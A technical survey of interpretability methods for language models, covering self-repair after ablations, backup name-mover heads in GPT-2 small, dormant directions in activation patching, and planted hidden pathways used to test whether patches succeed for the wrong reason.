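Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, observe that researchers often treat such interactions as a nuisance, and give examples where they carry medical information. Acid reflux can inflame the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. If the inflammation heals once the reflux stops, it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues, so the effect is an interaction. Radiation can permanently damage the gonads, which causes infertility even without further exposure, so the effect is purely indirect. The balance between INT and PIE thus distinguishes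 reversible from irreversible damage. In GPT-2 small, the same balance distinguishes a name mover, whose output raises the right name's score even in an unrelated sentence, from an induction head, whose output helps only when the rest of the circuit is carrying the right information.

Measuring both effects takes one more patched run per component and prompt pair than noising alone. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines noising and denoising in circuit discovery, because standard methods often find only some of the inputs to an OR gate. If INT is small on individual prompts, not just on average, the choice between noising and denoising matters little for that component. If INT is large, the score depends on the background prompt, and a ranking by single effects may leave out important components.

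INT is harder to interpret when the components don't have clear roles. The patterns in the Mary-and-John task are interpretable because Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads into types, partly by ablating groups of them. In a model where each function is spread over many components, an interaction may mix several relationships. Vaidvanathan and colleagues expect INT to guide the search for important combinations but not to replace it.

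For claims that an effect carries over from one state to another, Kadu and colleagues recommend running the two missing combinations, stating in advance which states and margins count, and measuring the numerical noise. They also warn against comparing single and joint patches over different ranges. Their single patches used values outside the range that real prompts produced, while an early version of their joint patches did not. In 105 of 185 runs, joint patching appeared to constrain at least one interaction less well than single patching. When both kinds of patch covered the same range, this happened in only nine runs.

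## When later components compensate for an ablation

Corrupting name-mover head 9.6 or 9.9 on a clean prompt barely hurts GPT-2 small's performance, if at all, although path patching showed that both heads strongly support the right name. Part of the reason is *self-repair*, in which later components change their outputs after an ablation, offsetting some of the loss. The ablation score then understates how much the ablated component contributed. Self-repair makes the network seem to switch to a spare mechanism when the usual one is missing, which would plainly violate the fixed-regime assumption, but researchers now dispute whether any switch occurs.

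### Direct and total effects of an ablation

Researchers detect self-repair by comparing two measures of the same component. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs $o_i$. Let $w_t$ be the vector that reads off the logit of token $t$, and let $S$ be the factor by which the final normalisation divides the stream. Leaving out constant terms,

$$\mathrm{logit}_t = \sum_i \frac{w_t \cdot o_i}{S}.$$

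The term for component $i$ is its *direct effect*, which researchers can compute from a run without interventions. (Here "direct effect" means a component's own contribution to the logits, whereas in earlier sections it meant the prompt's effect along paths that bypass the mediator.) The *total effect* of an ablation is the full change in the logit when the later components recompute.

The total effect of ablating a component can be smaller than its direct effect, even though the ablation removes the direct contribution and also deprives later components of information. For a linear example, suppose a component $c$ outputs 1, a later component outputs $r = -0.5c$, and the model's output is $c + r = 0.5$. The direct effect of $c$ is 1. Deleting $c$ also brings $r$ to zero, so the output falls from 0.5 to 0 and the total effect is only 0.5.

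The same rule gives the value of $r$ in both runs, and $r$ was already counteracting $c$ before the deletion. A researcher comparing the two runs would see that the contribution of $r$ had risen by 0.5, and might mistakenly conclude that the deletion had activated a compensating mechanism.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared direct and total effects in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the logit of the model's top prediction. To ablate an attention or MLP layer, they replaced its output at the last token with its output on a different prompt, and averaged over 15 such replacements.

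For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. In their examples, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the predicted token, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Like $r$ in the linear example, many late MLP layers normally lowered the predicted token's score, and lowered it less after the ablation.

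McGrath and colleagues then added up the changes in direct effect over all the later layers. Compensation was strongest when they ablated layers in the middle of the network, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer with a direct effect of 2 logits lowers the final logit by only about 0.6. When they ablated attention layer 23, compensation closely tracked the layer's direct effect across prompts, with an $R^2$ of 0.92, and almost all of it came from MLP layers. The relationship was weak for early layers, which affect the output almost entirely through later ones, and for the last layers, which have little after them to compensate.

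Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Dropout can't be the general explanation, because Chinchilla was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favor redundancy as dropout does, but they did not test this.

They also give two simple functions that would hide an ablation completely. Let $x$ equal $u$ in the ordinary run, and let the output be $y = x + f$. With *erasure*, $f = -x$, so the output is always 0. With self-repair in the strict sense, $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise, so the output stays at $u$ when $x$ is set to 0. The ablation has no total effect in either case, but only the self-repair function describes a component that contributes nothing until something fails. A component can behave this way without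 a switch, since the linear function $f = u - x$ is also 0 in the ordinary run and $u$ after the ablation.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a large change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads on ordinary text from The Pile, a large training dataset, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They define

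$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \mathrm{logit} - \Delta \mathrm{DE},$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where they had the largest direct effects. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating these heads still lowered the logit, and it varied greatly between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the head's original contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relationship to the result of the ablation.

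One cause is normalisation. If $S'$ is the scale factor after the ablation and no other component responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta \mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

Removing a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, perhaps because components that support the same token write in similar directions. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number, $S'$ instead of $S$, which amplifies everything that is left. If the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of $-0.5$, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss.

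Attention and MLP layers work in parallel in Pythia models, so only the final normalisation comes after the last attention layer. This allows a clean test of the normalisation's effect. For one head in that layer of Pythia-160M, the scale ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens when Rushing and Nanda replaced its output with one from other text, and on every selected token when they replaced it with zero. Across models, they found that rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They limited each token's value to between 0% and 100% because extreme values otherwise dominated the average, and they treat the figure as a rough indication.

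The other cause is neurons that oppose an earlier head, as $r$ opposes $c$. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure*, because ablating the head also removes the neurons' opposition to it. A few neurons can account for much of this effect. Of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer of Llama-7B, the one that compensated most made up for 10% of a late head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that compensate differ from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in directions that largely cancelled out.

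Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. They think it does limited harm to circuit discovery, where the goal is only to identify which components matter. A few components usually have far larger effects than the rest, so they still stand out even if self-repair hides a moderate share of each effect. The risk of overlooking a component that matters is greater for borderline components, and on narrow tasks where compensation is nearly complete.

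They also discuss a possible reason for self-repair, the *iterative inference hypothesis*. On this view, many layers each slightly improve the model's prediction, and several heads can do the same job. An early head's output signals that the job is done, so ablating that head removes the signal and a later head does the job instead. In support, they found a head in GPT-2 medium whose direct effect shrinks when they add its own output back to its input. They also fed the backup name movers the residual stream that the main name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names too. But later layers don't seem to compensate in the same way for previous-token and induction heads, so the hypothesis may apply only to some tasks.

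### Finding backups by removing the main heads

The name movers of GPT-2 small provide an extreme case of compensation. Gong and colleagues set the outputs of all three to zero and measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
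| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

MLP layers and the original embedding account for the small remainder. The name movers contribute 2.52 directly, but removing them lowers the total by only 0.28. The backups supply about half of the compensation, and the remaining heads, including the two negative name movers, supply the other half. The combined contribution of these remaining heads changes from counting against the right name to counting toward it.

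Scores for single heads don't reveal this compensation. When the three name movers and eight backups are ablated one at a time, the damage totals 0.67. Ablating all eleven together does 1.30, 1.9 times as much. For a random set of eleven heads, the separate effects roughly add up to the joint effect.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues proposed *conditional co-ablation*. The researcher supplies a set of main heads, and the method scores every other head $u$ by how much more it matters once that set is gone:

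1. Run the intact model and save its logits.
2. Ablate $u$ alone and record the change in the logits, $\delta_u$.
3. Ablate the main heads and save the new logits as a second baseline.
4. Ablate $u$ as well and record the change from that baseline, $\delta_{u \mid \text{main}}$.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4.

The size of a change $v$ is its variance over the vocabulary,

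$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

averaged over prompts, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ in the intact model. An equal shift in all logits counts as zero, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The subtraction in step 5 removes whatever importance the head already had, so a head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero.

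Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to detect by examining heads one at a time in the intact model. Suppose the logits are

$$z = z_{\text{rest}} + \big[q + (1 - q)\,b\big]\,w,$$

where $q$ is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are not, $b$ is the activation of a backup, and $w$ is what the main heads normally contribute. With $q = 1$, $b$ drops out of the formula. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and its gradient is zero. An irrelevant head that appears nowhere in the formula gives the same results, and it can have the same activation as well. Any score based on a single head's activation, gradient or ablation effect must therefore rate the two equally. When the main heads are gone, $q$ is 0 and the backup supplies all of $w$, while the irrelevant head still does nothing.

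Real backups aren't completely dormant, but they were still hard to find in the intact model. Gong and colleagues compared methods by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ablating heads one at a time and 0.665 for the best gradient-based attribution method. The eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest included four of the eight known backups.

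The result depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues selected, from 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Conditioning on these sets gave an average AUC of only about 0.40. Normalisation doesn't explain the result. When they froze the scale factors at their intact values, the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, and the AUC rose to 0.983.

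However, the proof doesn't cover scores that use information about several heads or about the task, and some of these can distinguish backup heads from other heads in the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely their activity varies with that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the right name gave 0.96.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the heads they found do the compensating. After removing the name movers, they froze the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the eight known backups and 0.27 when they froze random heads. They also added the top eight to a circuit without backups, which made its response to losing the name movers more like the full model's. The gap between the two responses, a measure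 of incompleteness, fell from 0.47 to 0.24. The gap was 0.30 for the circuit that Wang and colleagues published.

The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. In 11 of 12 tests covering four types of head, heads with higher scores tended to compensate more, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight larger models, the method found sets of induction heads that mattered more than random sets, though a gradient-based score from the intact model did about equally well on average. A researcher also has to know the main heads before using the method.

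### Compensation as a constant gain

All these studies removed a component completely and looked for others whose contributions changed. This tests only one ablation strength, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to its input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tests more strengths and argues that compensation is a constant opposing gain, present before any ablation.

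They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, the *core*, carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. If a core neuron has activation $a$ on the current prompt and $a'$ on its partner, a *dose* $\lambda$ sets it to

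$$m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \quad \Delta = a' - a.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two prompts, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

On this scale, an ordinary ablation gives a dose that the researcher hasn't chosen. Suppose a neuron has activation 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so $m = 3$ and $\Delta = -2$. Setting it to zero is then a dose of −3, which removes the signal for "true" and pushes the activation well past its normal value for "false". Inserting the neuron's average value gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be very large for pairs whose activations hardly differ. Copying a value from a random prompt may leave the signal almost intact or reverse it, depending on the prompt. This variation in dose could explain part of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed, since compensation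 varies with the dose even if the gain is constant. But Ahmad and colleagues didn't test their account on ordinary text.

They next measured how much a later neuron or other direction $r$ contributes to the answer at each dose. They gave $r$ its value from the partner prompt, with the partner's core neurons moved by the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much of the margin between the right and wrong answers disappeared. Their proposed law is

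$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

The constant $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes when the core no longer distinguishes true from false, and $\gamma_r$ is its gain. A direction with a negative gain is a *counterweight*, and one with a positive gain is a *relay*. For one counterweight neuron in Mistral-7B, both constants are about −0.4. Its contribution is therefore −0.8 in the intact model, −0.4 at a dose of 0, and about 0 when the core takes the partner's value. If we measured this neuron only before and after the intervention, it would seem to compensate for the intervention, although it has only stopped opposing the answer.

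Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 had a gain clearly different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. They chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so these proportions don't describe the network as a whole. For each direction, they fitted a line to its contribution at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used the line to predict the contribution at doses of ½ and −½. The $R^2$ of these predictions ranged from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama. The size of a gain correlated with how closely the weights of $r$ align with what the core writes, which suggests that the coupling is part of the trained network. The alignment doesn't predict the gain's sign.

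The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so predicting the responses at those doses shows that the response is smooth but not that it is exactly linear. A quadratic through the three fitted points predicted the held-out responses better. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and the law no longer holds. The main evidence also comes from a single task, and Ahmad and colleagues write that their results do not rule out components that activate only after an ablation.

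They repeated the test on the Mary-and-John task, swapping the signals of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 between paired prompts. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, all as counterweights. The negative name mover 10.7 had the largest gain in magnitude, at −0.89, and the next largest was −0.13. Two backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, hardly responded.

This partly conflicts with the results of Gong and colleagues, who found that the direct contribution of head 10.6 rose from 0.07 to 0.21. But they zeroed three name movers and measured the head's direct effect, whereas Ahmad and colleagues reversed the signal of two and measured the loss from swapping the later head. Heads labeled "backup" also behave differently from one another, and which of them seem to respond depends on the experiment. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, three of the backup heads barely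 changed in importance.

### Distinguishing a switch from a gain

The linear example can be extended to show how little complete deletions reveal. The output is again $c + r$, with $c = 1$ in the intact model, and the table compares three possible rules for $r$:

| Rule for $r$ | $r$ in the intact model | $r$ after deleting $c$ | Cost of deleting $c$ | Cost of deleting $r$ | Cost of deleting both |
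|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.5c$ | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| $0.6 - 0.5c$ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 if $c < 0.2$, otherwise 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The middle rule has a constant gain, yet $r$ looks like a dormant backup because it contributes little in the intact model and six times as much after the deletion. Deleting both components lowers the output by 1.8 times the sum of the separate drops, close to the ratio of 1.9 for the name movers and their backups. Conditional co-ablation would give $r$ a positive score, and freezing $r$ at 0.1 after deleting $c$ would lower the output by another 0.5. So none of these observations implies a change of regime, and neither does a total effect smaller than the direct effect.

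The bottom rule is a real switch, but it gives the same results as the constant gain in every deletion experiment and differs only at intermediate strengths. At $c = 0.5$, the constant gain makes $r$ equal to 0.35, while the switch leaves it at 0.1. Gong and colleagues tested this by scaling the name movers down in steps of a quarter. The average damage from ablating a backup rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This fits a gain better than a switch, although heads that switch at different points on different prompts could also produce a smooth average.

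A linear response doesn't prove that the regime is fixed either. In the formula from the dormancy proof, the backup contributes $(1-q)\,b$, which changes linearly as $q$ falls from 1 to 0. But the slope depends on $b$, because the main heads control how much of the backup's signal gets through. To detect this gating, a researcher would have to vary $b$ as well and check whether the slope changes, which it wouldn't if the gain were constant.

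Some evidence points to a change of regime. Rescaling is such a change by definition, since the normalisation factor differs between the intact and ablated runs. Attention patterns probably change too. Across the ten later heads that Ahmad and colleagues tested on the Mary-and-John task, the size of the gain correlated at 0.82 with how strongly the weights connect the name movers' output to the head's queries. There was no such relationship for keys or values. The name movers therefore seem to influence where later heads attend, even though the heads' measured responses are nearly linear. This change in attention is not necessarily abnormal, because the name movers' signal also varies between natural prompts.

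Removing the name movers can't change the outputs of two of the eight known backups, 9.0 and 9.7. These two heads are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and before the third, 10.0, so their inputs stay the same. If they matter more after the removal, it's because later layers or the final normalisation process their outputs differently.

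## When the patched state is one the model never reaches

Self-repair can make a component look less important than it is, but a patch can also exaggerate a component's importance by producing the expected answer through a part of the network that plays no role on natural prompts. The experiment then seems to succeed even though it violates the assumption of normal processing, which is that the later network treats a patched value as it would in an ordinary run. The three-unit ReLU network in the first section was designed to behave this way. Researchers have argued about how often this happens in language models and have tried to detect it.

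### Patching along a dormant direction

Many experiments patch an activation along a single direction and leave the rest of it alone. If $h$ is the activation in the base run, $h'$ the activation in the donor run and $v$ a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v .$$

This changes the answer only if the two runs differ along $v$ and moving the activation along $v$ affects later layers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) pointed out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that $v$ can get these properties from two unrelated directions.

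Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $p$ and $q$. The value of $p$ differs between prompts, but no later component reads it, so its direction is *causally disconnected*. The value of $q$ is 0 on every natural prompt but would change the answer if it were anything else, so its direction is *dormant*. Let the base activation be $(-1, 0)$ and the donor activation $(1, 0)$. Patching $p$ alone has no effect because nothing reads it, and patching $q$ alone has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. But if $v$ is the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, then $v \cdot h' - v \cdot h = \sqrt2$, and the patched activation is

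$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt2 \cdot \frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0, 1).$$

The difference in $p$ has moved $q$ to 1, a value it never has on a natural prompt, and the answer changes.

With one more unit, the result looks exactly like a successful patch. Makelov and colleagues consider a network that turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Only $h_3$ carries the signal. Patching along the diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$ with a donor input $x'$ gives the state

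$$\left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\ \frac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right)$$

and the output $x'$. Patching $h_3$ also gives $x'$, so the output alone can't tell a researcher which of the two directions the network normally uses.

An MLP layer has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity, three quarters of the total, have no effect on the layer's output. These dimensions form the *null space* of the layer's output matrix.

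Makelov and colleagues looked for a dormant direction in the Mary-and-John task. They paired prompts that listed the names in opposite orders and tried to make the model prefer the wrong name by swapping only the information about order. They trained the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS) in MLP layer 8 at the last token. This layer lies between the S-inhibition heads, which write the position signal, and the name movers, which read it, but earlier researchers had found that it contributes little to the task. For comparison, they also applied DAS to the residual stream just after this layer.

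| Patched at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without the part that name-mover queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

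A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The residual-stream direction passes every check, and it closely matches the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when a part of it that cannot affect the output by itself is removed, and patching the entire layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, so such a direction is weak evidence of what the layer has learned.

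They expect the same problem in any MLP layer that lies between two communicating components. The layer reads a residual stream that contains the signal, so its neuron activations differ between the two prompts, including along directions in the null space of its output matrix. That matrix can write in any direction of the stream, so some combination of neurons can produce the same effect as the signal. Adding this combination to a null-space direction that differs between the prompts gives a patch that seems to work.

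Dormant directions may explain why editing a fact in GPT-2 XL works at layers where tracing finds little effect. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's weight edits with interventions on a single direction, which were very similar to the edits in layers 20 to 35. Without their null-space part, the approximations raised the probability of the new answer by less than a thousandth of the possible increase. An edit can therefore succeed by using a dormant direction, even if the layer doesn't store the fact.

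### Whether the direction is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called the MLP direction an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that natural activations usually vary in the null space too, so a direction the network really uses can have a large null-space component.

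Their example is $h_3$ in the small linear network. Its null-space part is $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and the remainder is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. With a base input of 1 and a donor input of 5, patching $h_3$ gives an output of 5, while patching along the remainder gives only 1.8. By this test, the one direction that carries the signal would count as an illusion.

That calculation uses the remaining vector at its reduced length of 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before patching. With rescaling, the output becomes 5, the full effect. This removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make it larger. The rescaled test has a different weakness in this network, which is that the diagonal direction also passes. Because the network has only one output, removing the null-space part from either direction leaves the same vector. An MLP layer with 768 outputs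 doesn't have this limitation, so the toy network is little evidence of how well the test works in GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the evidence is stronger. Only 4.2% of answers switched, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure, since they have seen figures around 85% in other work. A large relative fall in logit difference can also be unimportant. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves. In GPT-2 small, however, the logit difference starts at about 3.5, so a 46.7% fall is about 1.6 logits, and a few components with effects of this size could together switch the answer. For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only return the donor's answer, and Wu and colleagues doubt that it would work for any other fact.

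The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues reran the experiment, the residual-stream direction switched the answer in about 70% of cases and the MLP direction in 4%. Both groups also agree that the geometry is common. The MLP layer may contain two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel, with the patch changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, partly because the same thing happens with random weights. Either way, the layer as a whole contributes almost nothing to the position signal in an ordinary run, so a successful patch inside it would mislead anyone tracing the model's normal pathway.

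### How patches leave the natural range

A dormant direction requires special circumstances, but mixing two natural states can easily produce an unnatural one, as Grant and colleagues argue geometrically. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero. The states $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt2$ from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge.

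They prove that the only convex shapes that always avoid this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the neuron axes. In any other convex shape, the range of one neuron depends on the value of another, and some patch will break that dependence. The argument covers patches that replace part of a vector. Replacing the whole residual vector at one token inserts a state that the model reached on the donor prompt, although that state may never occur together with the states at the other tokens.

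Grant and colleagues then compared patched states with the natural states they were meant to imitate, for three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. They tested it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features. Its reconstruction, which they took from layer 25 of the same Llama model, is only approximate.
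- Boundless DAS is a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. They used the setting of an earlier study of a model with 7 billion parameters.

Grant and colleagues measured the *earth mover's distance*, which is the average distance the points in one cloud would have to move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the patched states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. This was true even of swaps with high behavioural accuracy. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods, because a state can differ from natural ones without affecting the conclusion.

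### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is *harmless* if it doesn't affect the computation a researcher wants to explain. For example, a change in the null space of the next weight matrix doesn't affect that matrix's output. Similarly, if later layers use only a variable's sign, changing its magnitude doesn't affect the output, even if it creates a combination of values that no prompt produces. But a change in the null space can be irrelevant to a claim about the layer's output and still invalidate a claim about its individual neurons.

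*Pernicious* divergence activates a hidden pathway, as in the ReLU example. It can also happen without any inactive units. Consider the output

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12(h_3 + h_4),$$

in a network where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal on every natural input and so always cancel. A base state $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ gives $y = 1$, and a donor state $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ gives $y = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ produces $(1, 3, 1, 1)$ and $y = -1$, the donor's output. The natural difference between the two outputs comes entirely from $h_3$ and $h_4$, but the experiment seems to show that $h_2$ determines the answer. Each number in the patched state is within its normal range, and only the combination is new.

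Some effects of divergence appear only in contexts other than those tested. Grant and colleagues extended their ReLU network with a third class, C, and an extra signal from the context. One patched state gives the expected class A when the signal is below 0.75 but class C when it is higher, whereas natural states never give class C when the signal is below 1. A patch can therefore look correct on every test prompt and fail on others, and nobody can test every context.

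To keep patched states closer to natural ones, they add a penalty when training DAS. For each swap, they collect natural states that have the variable values the patched state should have, and average them to get a target $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$. The *counterfactual latent loss* for a patched state $\hat h$ is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CL}} = \frac12 \|\hat h - h_{\mathrm{CL}}\|^2 - \frac12 \cos(\hat h, h_{\mathrm{CL}}).$$

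The loss is small when $\hat h$ is close to the target and points in the same direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, giving this loss a small weight reduced the distance from natural states without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. In a synthetic task with known variables, training on a version of this loss alone cut the distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The resulting directions were also more accurate on classes outside their training data. Across 30 training runs, the distance from natural states predicted 73% of the variance in that accuracy.

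The method needs natural examples with the right combination of values, and the researchers had to generate these specially for the large model. It also penalises both harmless and pernicious divergence. Grant and colleagues note that a smaller distance lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it, and they had no general way to tell which divergences are pernicious.

### Planting pathways in real models

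Nobody knows which successful patches in a real model work for the wrong reason. So Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created cases with known answers by adding hidden pathways to four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one of their two main tasks, the model chooses "he" or "she" after text such as "The king from Paris said that". In the other, it chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet".

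Each pathway unit reads the input of an MLP layer later than the patched site. Its activation is

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b),$$

where $x$ is that input, $u$ is a chosen direction, and the threshold $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any prompt in the benchmark. Every unit is therefore silent on all these prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. A patch that pushes $u \cdot x$ above the threshold activates the unit, which can then change the answer. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in four versions:

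- new units that write directly to the residual stream;
- extra input to one existing neuron;
- extra input spread over 64 existing neurons;
- extra input spread over 128 existing neurons, each limited to its natural range.

In the last version, only the combination of neuron values is unnatural, as in the example with $h_1$ and $h_2$.

Switching the pathways off shows which patches depended on them. A patch that gives the expected answer only while the pathways are on is a *wrong-mechanism success*. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions, including full patches, mean-difference patches and several kinds of DAS.

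Liu and Chen found that an unusual state at the patched site was a poor sign of a wrong-mechanism success. They measured how far each patched state was from its nearest natural neighbours, and from a flat surface fitted to those neighbours. They then used AUROC (the AUC of the previous section), where 0.5 is chance, to score how well these distances identified wrong-mechanism successes. On the gender task, the scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes were generally closer to natural states than the genuine ones. On the other task, no score was above 0.62. A likely reason is that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change in the state change the answer, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one.

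### Clamping the later neurons

A better test looks at what happens after the patch. For each later MLP neuron at the last token, Liu and Chen recorded its range of activations in natural runs with each answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end. They then repeated the patched run and forced every neuron to stay within its range for the answer the patch had produced. If $\mathrm{LD}$ is the patched logit difference and $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clamp}}$ the logit difference after this clamping, the *hidden-pathway contribution* (HPC) is

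$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\!\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{clamp}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |\mathrm{LD}|}.$$

A value of 1 means that clamping removed as much support for the answer as the model typically has on a natural prompt. Divergence in the null space scores zero, because it never reaches the later neurons. The test needs natural prompts but no information about the planted pathways.

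When a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural range, HPC detected wrong-mechanism successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model. Liu and Chen treat this as a sanity check, since clamping is designed to catch such activity. For newly added units, the natural range is zero, so clamping switches them off.

Pathways that keep every neuron within its range are the harder test. For these, Liu and Chen also tried moving the later activity onto a surface fitted to similar natural activity before clamping it. This move can correct unusual combinations of neuron values.

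| Model | Gender: clamping | Gender: fitted surface, then clamping | Is/are: clamping | Is/are: fitted surface, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The extra step helps in most cases but leaves two near chance, so a low HPC doesn't establish that the model used its normal mechanism.

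### Searches that find the planted pathways

Training a direction makes the problem worse because it rewards only the expected answer. Liu and Chen ran DAS on models that contained planted pathways. On the gender task, when the pathways pushed neurons outside their range, 81% to 100% of the successes got more than half of their support from these pathways. On the is/are task, that share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. When every neuron stayed in range, the share on the gender task was only 6% to 25%.

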